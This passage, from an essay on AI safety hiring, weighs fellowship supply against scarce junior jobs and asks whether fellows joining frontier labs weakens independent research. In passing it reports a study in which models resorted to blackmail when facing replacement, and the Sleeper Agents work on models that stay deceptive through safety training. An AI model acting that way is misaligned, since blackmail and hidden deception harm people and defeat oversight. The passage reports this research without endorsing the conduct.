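| Nonprofits | 440 | 205 |
| Public institutions | 386 | 186 |
| Universities | 229 | 196 |
| AI labs | 645 | 239 |
| Employers not sorted | 1,954 | 745 |

Nonprofits, public institutions and universities together advertised about 196 research jobs a year. Adding all the unsorted employers, many of them small companies, raises this to about 444. If 2,000 to 2,500 people finish fellowships in a year, that is between 4.5 and 13 people for each research job advertised outside the labs.

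The real ratio could be better, because employers fill many jobs without advertising and one advertisement can lead to several hires. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that advertisements rose from an average of 63 a month in 2023 to 105 in 2024, so a three-year average probably understates current demand. But fellows have to compete for these jobs with people who already work in the field.

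Technical fellows who want to work for a government depend heavily on one employer, the UK AI Security Institute, which placed 215 of the 386 advertisements from public institutions. The other public institutions together advertised only 20 jobs that asked for software engineering.

Few of the jobs are clearly meant for beginners. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) covers 69 vacancies collected from the hiring systems of eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four, had a junior title or asked for two years' experience or less, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Most of the other titles didn't indicate seniority, so some of those jobs may also be open to beginners. Anthropic's vacancies had a similar share of junior jobs.

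### Why employers take so few beginners

In late 2025 John Teichman conducted interviews for MATS with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks and government bodies. Teichman concluded that technical organisations mainly lack senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation may be unable to hire more juniors even when it has the money. A few larger organisations had enough supervisors but were constrained by internal limits on headcount.

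Employers short of supervisors want people who can already work alone, because a bad hire takes up a lot of senior researchers' time. They trust a reference from a researcher they know, or their own experience of working with a candidate, more than interviews, credentials or even published papers. A fellowship can give a candidate that reference, but it can't give the employer another supervisor.

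Interviewees also thought AI was making it harder for beginners to get hired. Experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written badly designed code and tell it what to fix. Junior engineers more often accept the code, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. For now they mostly want people who can run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda, but most of the technical organisations thought that people who can invent new agendas would become more valuable within two years. A fellow who spends four months on a mentor's question mainly gets practice at running experiments within an existing agenda.

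These are forecasts, and MATS has not systematically checked the accuracy of its similar 2024 report. Teichman also describes the study as a synthesis of impressions, with fewer interviews on governance than on technical work.

The employers had six suggestions for programmes such as MATS:

- Assess candidates for longer. In a three-month project, it is hard to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.
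- Offer four-week work trials. These would produce less research but let employers screen four or five times as many people.
- Have every mentor complete a standard evaluation that covers qualities such as independence and research judgement.
- Let technical fellows practise on a large shared codebase, as they would in a company.
- Place policy fellows in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks, because they can't learn how institutions work from reading alone.
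- Teach fellows about the field as a whole, including forecasting and the economics of computing.

The standard evaluation could be especially useful to people leaving a lab's own fellowship. A nonprofit may not know whether Anthropic turned a fellow down for lack of ability or lack of a suitable vacancy, and a detailed evaluation from the mentor could help it judge. But all six suggestions would mainly make fellows easier to assess or better prepared, and would not give a small nonprofit another senior researcher next year.

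MATS has an interest in these conclusions because it trains the people in question. In its report, MATS calls fellowships crucial to hiring and appeals for donations at the end. The finding about supervisors is more credible because it works against MATS's interest. If employers can't take on the juniors already available, training more won't solve the problem.

A more optimistic survey, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), partly supports this view. Barnes reported that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a short course or a fellowship, could be enough for many jobs. But the respondents who said so excluded technical AI research, which most of these fellowships prepare people for.

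### Shortages of managers and grantmakers

Żurek's review identifies shortages of people in other roles that research depends on. Organisations struggle to find research managers and experienced heads of operations. Without a good head of operations, a nonprofit may be unable to take on researchers it can afford. There are also too few field-builders, who run training programmes and match candidates with employers.

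Kairos and Constellation report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified people. They say a vacancy for a programme manager or similar generalist may get hundreds of applications, but often no more than five from people who meet the basic requirements. They counted about seven fellowships for non-research work, with around 300 places in 2026. Their post advertised their own new programme for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage of qualified generalists.

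Employers may be making the shortage worse by insisting on people who already know AI safety well. In *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, several people argued that a capable senior professional can learn enough about the field in weeks for most generalist jobs, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. A commenter who runs a career bootcamp was surprised to hear of a shortage, because it attracts many experienced people who want to move into AI safety. Another comment, on Żurek's review, pointed to the environmental movement, which has decades of experience in field-building.

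Money also reaches organisations slowly. Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, although they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Żurek thinks Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money. A founder whose project falls outside its remit therefore has few other places to apply.

Żurek had been in the field for only four months and warned that much of the review relies on material from MATS and its co-director, Ryan Kidd. The review therefore can't independently confirm Teichman's study. Żurek also found almost no recent public information about hiring in governance, so the evidence of a bottleneck is strongest for technical research.

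### What happens when training grows faster than hiring

A fellowship uses much less of a supervisor's time than a permanent job does. Suppose a senior researcher mentors three fellows in each of three cohorts a year, and so helps to train nine people. If the same researcher can manage only two junior employees at a time, and each needs two years of close supervision, the team can hire only one a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a field can train many more people than it can employ without anyone planning it.

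Some of the people left over do another fellowship, as about a fifth of the alumni in Christopher Clay's data had done. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) lists one participant who already had a doctorate in AI alignment and had completed two technical safety fellowships. Their new project was about authoritarianism, so a change of topic may explain the third fellowship better than a lack of jobs. Others live on short grants, and those who can't afford to wait go back to their old careers or join whichever safety employer is hiring. If the labs add supervisors and posts faster than nonprofits do, more fellows will end up at labs even if they would prefer to work elsewhere.

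Nobody seems to have measured how many people take each route. Kairos identified around 80 people who had moved into full-time jobs at core safety organisations after taking part in its programmes, which it called a conservative estimate. That is few compared with the 500 or more people in one round of SPAR, though many of them are still students. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, so competition for places and later for jobs is likely to increase.

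### Who is hiring in 2026

The labs are large employers for this field. On 11 November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 39 safety, policy and security vacancies at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, a total of 95. It also listed at least 129 vacancies across 21 nonprofits, think tanks and smaller firms, including 17 at FAR.AI, 15 at Constellation, 11 at Apollo and 5 at Redwood. The outside total is too low because the page gave no number for METR or the UK AI Security Institute.

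The independent field had more vacancies in total than the three labs, but only about six per organisation, compared with 32 per lab. Many of the outside jobs were in operations, policy or biosecurity. The labs' vacancies don't all suit research fellows either. In Żurek's three years of data, 49% of the labs' advertisements listed information security skills and only 37% listed research skills.

Vacancies don't show how quickly an employer is growing, and the labs don't publish yearly figures for their safety staff. The best indication of growth is Kidd's remark in January that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling each year. People Matters' *OpenAI to grow workforce by nearly 80% in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to around 8,000 by the end of 2026. Those figures cover the whole company, including sales, and don't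 indicate the size of its safety teams.

Some independent organisations are growing quickly too. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to a CNBC report summarised on Simplify's *METR* page. METR may spend this money over several years. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR wrote that it had hired researchers from top doctoral programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of a nonprofit. These are the kind of senior staff the field lacks, but most new fellows could not have filled those jobs.

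Demand for outside evaluators may create more work of this kind. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand frontier models but hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Former lab researchers have the right expertise but may need to sell their shares before taking such work.

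Kairos is growing faster still, from three people in January to 12 later in the year, and aims to reach 18 by the end of December. Coefficient Giving has given it $50 million for two years. Part of that money will pay for more training, which will increase the number of job seekers before the number of jobs.

Pay makes it harder for nonprofits to compete for the senior people they need. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Kairos offers up to $270,000 for senior roles and up to $200,000 for generalists, including a research manager for SPAR. OpenAI pays machine learning engineers on its Integrity team, which works to prevent misuse, between $266,000 and $555,000 plus shares, according to *AI safety, trust and integrity roles proliferate as a standalone career track* (Bennett, 2026). The jobs aren't equivalent and neither is purely research, so they give only a rough idea of the gap between researchers'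 salaries. Lab fellowships can also make a nonprofit job look badly paid, since a stipend of $3,850 a week comes to about $200,000 over a full year, the most Kairos pays a generalist.

### What would create more places

New organisations would add jobs outside the labs. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a post written when MATS was still called SERI MATS, already argued for them after a hiring round that drew far more good candidates than the organisation could take. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that the field drives potential founders away by giving researchers more status. Kidd also accused grantmakers of sometimes deliberately slowing the growth of young organisations. Kidd is a founder and so has an interest in the question, which the post acknowledges.

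One commenter was wary of encouraging junior people to found organisations, because founders constantly have to make hard judgements without a mentor and may not find out for a long time which ones were wrong. This is a good objection to treating a start-up as the natural next step for a fellow who can't find a job. It applies less to an experienced manager, or to a researcher who has already led a team. Żurek found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders, and thought it might instead give them too little support. Several incubators already exist, and Kairos plans to open another in early 2027, mainly for non-technical projects. MATS's new founding track serves a similar purpose.

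Longer grants would help people who are nearly ready to work independently. A researcher with six months of funding has to start applying for the next grant almost immediately, and will avoid any project that might take a year to show results. With two years, they could finish a difficult project, build a record that an employer can judge and perhaps begin to supervise others. A grant attached to a host organisation would also provide colleagues. But grantmakers would have to choose more carefully, because each mistake would waste more money.

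More grantmakers could make founding support and longer grants easier to get. Experts disagree about how senior grantmakers must be. 80,000 Hours recommends becoming an expert in the field first, but some of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers started there early in their careers. Coefficient Giving now also takes MATS fellows as junior grantmakers. The fellows help investigate grants and plan new projects, including new organisations, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

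Senior posts would do most to relieve the shortage of supervision. A funder could pay a nonprofit to hire an experienced research manager from a university or company, who could then take on juniors the nonprofit now turns away. Two participants in a programme for generalists run by Kairos and Constellation have set up a three-day workshop for experienced professionals who are considering AI safety, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026). Persuading ten good managers to move could open more junior jobs than adding another cohort of fellows, provided that nonprofits will hire managers who are still learning about AI safety.

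## Is a researcher hired by a lab a loss to the independent field?

Junior jobs outside the labs are so scarce that many of the fellows hired for lab safety teams would probably not have found one. The independent field loses little when labs hire these fellows. People disagree more about fellows who have a choice, such as someone with offers from both Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Some think that person should join the lab to be close to the most capable models. Others think labs already get too many of the good people, or that nobody who worries about AI should help a frontier lab.

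### The exchange over MATS's retrospective

MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort which employers they wanted to see at a careers fair. The top three, according to its 2024 retrospective, were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, suspected that most fellows could do more good at a government safety institute, at METR or in a new organisation.

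Akash did not object to lab safety teams themselves, and accepted that joining one was sometimes the best choice. But labs are popular and pay well, so Akash thought they needed a nonprofit's help with recruiting much less than governments did. Akash asked whether "serving as an upskilling program for the scaling labs" (another name for frontier labs) was the best use of MATS.

Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and admitted he was biased, defended the fellows' preferences. He thought it extremely important that whoever builds artificial general intelligence has a world-class alignment team, and pointed out that some research needs direct access to frontier models. He also expected early-career researchers to learn more at a lab, especially about engineering, because they would have more skilled colleagues. His defence covered only safety teams, and he agreed that it would be bad if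 fellows were joining capabilities teams.

Nanda also argued that some specialists had few potential employers outside the labs. About 44% of the cohort worked on interpretability, where the main outside employers Nanda could name were Apollo and various university groups. Redwood was doing good work on AI control but, as far as Nanda knew, wasn't hiring. For people who test models, Nanda saw good arguments for working at either a lab or an outside evaluator.

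The point about access is weaker now for evaluators because METR has new access at Anthropic, but it still holds for someone who wants to study how a frontier model changes during training. The point about engineering is a good reason to start a career at a lab, but the independent field benefits from the engineering people learn there only if some of them later leave.

Akash replied that MATS chooses both the mentors and the fellows, so it strongly influences what fellows want to work on. People may want lab jobs because they like the labs' research, but they may also pick that research to get those jobs. ERA, the Cambridge programme, planned to have two thirds of its fellows work on governance or technical governance, and Akash wanted MATS to move towards a similar mix.

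Ryan Kidd of MATS answered that the constraint was a shortage of mentors. MATS had approached 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security for its next two cohorts, and seven had expressed interest. That was a fair answer in 2024, but governance still made up only about 10% of the cohort in January 2026, when MATS had far more money and more would-be mentors than it could use.

Kidd conceded that fellows might choose between two useful jobs on pay and working conditions, without considering what happens when everyone else does the same. Kidd wrote that MATS would add to this problem only if the labs kept hiring and governance organisations failed to make attractive offers, and thought both unlikely. Anthropic's Alignment Science team has grown fast since then, so Kidd seems to have been wrong about lab hiring. Akash's worry about numbers is therefore stronger today than when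 Akash raised it.

### Whether people change inside a lab

A more serious objection is that the labs' race to build more capable AI creates much of the danger, so a programme that supplies them with staff may add to it. Safety researchers may join a lab hoping to make it more careful, but working there may change them instead. Kidd was sympathetic to this concern, writing that well-intentioned young researchers "might experience value drift" or find it hard to promote a safety culture or sound the alarm. MATS planned a workshop on lab safety culture for that summer.

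Kidd also reported reassuring ratings from mentors of how committed each fellow was to reducing the risks from AI. The median was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows scored at least 6. A score of 5 meant the fellow was partly motivated by the risks but might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient.

Another commenter was not reassured, because many of the mentors worked at labs or closely with them. If the worry is that people join labs for prestige, mentors who made the same choice are poor judges. Kidd then split the ratings by type of mentor.

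| | Lab mentors | Other mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of their fellows | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Share of fellows rated 6 or higher | 78% | 90% |

Lab mentors supervised 63% of the fellows rated 5 or lower, but Kidd's figures imply that they supervised only about a third of the whole cohort. Kidd thought that lab mentors were stricter judges or that their fellows were less committed, and probably both. The commenter thought lower commitment was a much more likely explanation than strictness.

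The ratings can't show whether values drift, since mentors gave them before anyone had taken a lab job. To find out, MATS would have to ask alumni the same questions after a few years at a lab and compare their answers with those of alumni who went elsewhere.

There is some evidence that lab staff can still speak out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff who remained there publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads a team and would have little trouble finding another job, whereas a former fellow in a first permanent post has more to lose by speaking out.

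Staff who speak out may still not change how their company behaves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *talent needs in technical ai safety* described conversations with people at several labs, who were generally not optimistic about changing their employer's culture and put more hope in standards that might one day become regulation. The impression from OpenAI was that there was no point in trying. This is one person's account of private conversations from some years ago, but it suggests that a programme should justify lab placements by the research junior staff do there rather than by an expectation that they will reform the lab.

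Kidd supported lab placements for reasons that did not depend on reform. Kidd wanted lab safety teams to be larger, with more experienced and committed people, and thought MATS gave those teams a stronger pool of applicants. Even in capabilities work, Kidd would rather have some people who care about safety, though MATS also has to consider that it made them better researchers.

### From 10:1 to 7:1

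In another online discussion, a commenter used made-up numbers to defend programmes that send some people into capabilities work. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme adds 500 people to each. The new totals are 10,500 and 1,500, so the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which the commenter called much better.

A better ratio isn't necessarily a better outcome, however. If *s* is the good that one more safety researcher does and *c* is the harm that one more capabilities researcher does, then

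Net effect = 500*s* − 500*c*

This is positive only if *s* is larger than *c*. If a capabilities researcher does twice as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the programme has made things worse even though the ratio has fallen to 7:1.

The argument therefore depends on how many new capabilities researchers one new safety researcher can offset. Kidd estimated about 100 for a researcher of median ability, but thought 10 was not a crazy answer. The table applies these estimates, and two less favourable ones, to the invented programme and to nine typical MATS alumni, eight of whom work on safety and one on capabilities. Each unit in the table is the harm done by one capabilities researcher.

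| One safety researcher offsets | 500 people into each | 8 into safety, 1 into capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 capabilities researchers | +49,500 | +799 |
| 10 capabilities researchers | +4,500 | +79 |
| 1 capabilities researcher | 0 | +7 |
| One eighth of a capabilities researcher | −438 | 0 |

MATS does harm on this measure only if one capabilities researcher does more damage than eight safety researchers can make up for. Few people in the discussion seemed to believe anything like that. The result for the invented programme depends much more on how the two kinds of researcher are weighted, because its harm and good cancel out only if one capabilities researcher does as much harm as one safety researcher does good.

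An estimate of 10 could come from a simple model. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive after 100,000 person-years of capabilities work. With 10,000 capabilities researchers, that takes ten years, and 1,000 safety researchers complete 10,000 person-years of work in the meantime. If 500 people join each side, dangerous AI arrives after about nine and a half years, but safety researchers have completed roughly 14,300 person-years by then. In this model, one new safety researcher adds as much safety work as ten new capabilities researchers take away, and the total amount of safety work depends only on the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers.

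But some preparations can't be sped up by adding researchers. A parliament may need several years to pass a law, and governments may need longer to negotiate a treaty. For them, the programme has only reduced the time to prepare by half a year. Someone who expects technical research to solve the problem will find the ratio argument much more convincing than someone who is counting on regulation.

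The argument also depends on reliably sorting people into the two groups. One commenter feared that methods for keeping today's models under control may speed up capabilities without helping to align systems far more intelligent than people. The dispute over two papers from the Anthropic Fellows Program raised the same difficulty. If half of MATS's safety alumni did work of this kind, and it were as harmful as ordinary capabilities work, the 8:1 ratio would become 4:5. That is an extreme assumption, and even then, by Kidd's estimate, the programme would do far more good than harm.

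One commenter in the discussion wrote that efforts to build up the AI safety field had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that anyone who counts those companies would probably judge the efforts strongly harmful so far. Another replied that the efforts should then also get credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks, without which the world would be less aware of them. This commenter also expected any future acceleration of AI from such efforts to be much smaller, because so much money now goes into AI for other reasons.

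None of this separates safety jobs inside the labs from those outside them. A different commenter proposed separating them by asking whether a programme mostly sends people to places whose incentives favour building more powerful AI, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. Anthropic's safety team and METR might do equally good research and still differ in these incentives.

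### Influence without hiring

A lab can also affect the independent field through people it never hires. A fellow who leaves with one paper on a mentor's topic and a reference from that mentor will naturally look for work on the same topic. Kidd saw this in the winter 2023–24 cohort, where fellows generally liked the idea of working at a government institute or an evaluator but preferred to continue the research they had begun.

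Labs can influence applicants even before a programme starts. Anthropic gave its fellowship applicants examples of earlier work in each of its research areas, including its scheme for rewarding people who find ways round its safeguards and "Sleeper Agents", a study of models that stay deceptive despite safety training. An applicant who wants to make a good impression will read this work and probably suggest a follow-up.

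The results can be unfavourable to the labs. Anthropic also describes a fellows' project in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail and other harmful behaviour when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals.

Labs also change direction. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from its ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer models. The team now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and checks its progress with experiments. Nanda also leads a MATS stream, so the new approach will probably reach many fellows who never work at Google DeepMind. It may well be the better approach, but if it turns out to be a mistake, the field will need people elsewhere who kept working on the old one.

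*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2 December 2026) is the most recent attempt to map what fellows work on. Garg collected the public lists of projects and mentor streams from MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Pivotal fellowship, then tagged each entry with research themes. Garg had spent months reading such lists while applying for jobs in AI safety, mostly without success, and came to see each project as a senior researcher's bet on what will matter. The first theme in the findings is mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the individual steps inside a model.

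No lab runs any of the four programmes, so they are a good place to look for lab influence that doesn't come through hiring. But a count of themes can't show who chose them. Interpretability might be common because lab mentors favour it, or because it needs little computing and universities like it too. To find out, someone would have to add each mentor's employer to a list like Garg's and compare lab mentors' projects with other mentors' projects within each programme. If the two groups offered a similar mix, either the labs would have less influence over topics than critics fear, or the other mentors would already have adopted the labs' priorities. Older project lists could help show which group took up a theme first.

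### Joining Anthropic, or leaving it

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led research on the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He gave his reasons and went through the objections in unusual detail in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

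Carlsmith considered the objection that Anthropic is already "sucking up too much of the AI safety community's talent". He called this a real concern because it could produce groupthink, discourage people from criticising Anthropic, and leave the field too exposed if one company goes wrong. Some of the people might also be more useful elsewhere. He was willing to add to the problem because he thought the job suited him and that he could do it notably better at Anthropic than anywhere else. He advised others to think hard about how useful they would be there compared with at a nonprofit, a government or another company.

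Carlsmith's reasons don't apply well to someone who has just finished a fellowship. He had published his main views on AI before he joined Anthropic, which made it easier to notice if the company was changing them. He had also agreed with Anthropic that he needed its approval only for public writing about his own work there, and he intended to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave. A junior researcher has usually published little and has less power to negotiate.

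Carlsmith's answer to people who think Anthropic does more harm than good has a similar difficulty. He disagreed with them on balance, but argued that a safety researcher could be right to work at a harmful organisation if their own contribution was good. By default, he wrote, a new employee should expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing. Someone who designs their own role may be able to avoid this, but someone who runs experiments on a question chosen by a manager has much less control and depends more on the manager's judgement.

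One reader thought Carlsmith's post made a complete case against working at Anthropic but then reached the opposite conclusion, and suggested that he could have campaigned for an international treaty instead. Most readers who voted on that comment disagreed with it. Carlsmith had supported international restraint in the post, but argued that the world also needs to learn how to make AI safe, and that labs can help bring about restraint by sharing evidence of danger.

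Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of deep learning, came to the opposite conclusion in an open letter that October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that only insiders have. But he argued that safety work at the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with their goal of releasing the next model.

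Bengio has an interest in the answer because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and told readers that it lacked time "and people like you". His letter is still relevant to the shortage of jobs outside the labs. He reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, nearly three times what METR had recently raised. If LawZero spends some of that money on junior posts, more fellows will have an alternative to joining a lab.

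The letter was for researchers who already work at frontier companies, the experienced people nonprofits most need. A new fellow who turned down Anthropic on Bengio's advice might not find another safety job. They could still reasonably refuse if they believed that working at a lab was wrong or that their work would speed up the race, but they shouldn't assume that refusing would give the independent field another researcher.

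### Researchers who have gone back

Some people do leave a lab for independent work. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that the political will to slow down won't appear while only the companies can see what they are building. An AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. At METR, Benton hoped to show that independent checks are possible.

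This is close to the best outcome a supporter of lab placements could hope for. METR gained someone who knows from the inside how a lab does safety research, and Anthropic lost a researcher who had been listed as a mentor for its fellowship.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and went on to work on *AI 2027*, is a better example of a safety researcher returning to the independent field than Coxon, who quit Anthropic. Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reproduced the note in which Coxon described three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon was therefore leaving capabilities work, and the note is no evidence that safety researchers go back to the independent field.

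Nobody seems to have counted how often such moves happen, but lower pay and the possible need to sell shares probably keep them uncommon. Benton also described former colleagues who feared the systems they were building but expected less conscientious people to replace them if they left.

Even if few researchers leave labs for nonprofits, those who do could matter to the independent field. Suppose labs hire 40 fellows, and four of them move to nonprofits after five years. If nonprofits could have employed only ten of the 40 at the start, they have given up ten beginners and later gained four people who may be able to supervise others. Whether nonprofits are better off depends on how many juniors each of the four can take on, and on how many of the original ten would have become supervisors anyway. Programmes could find out how often people return by asking alumni for their full work history,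 since their current job alone doesn't show whether they came back or never left.
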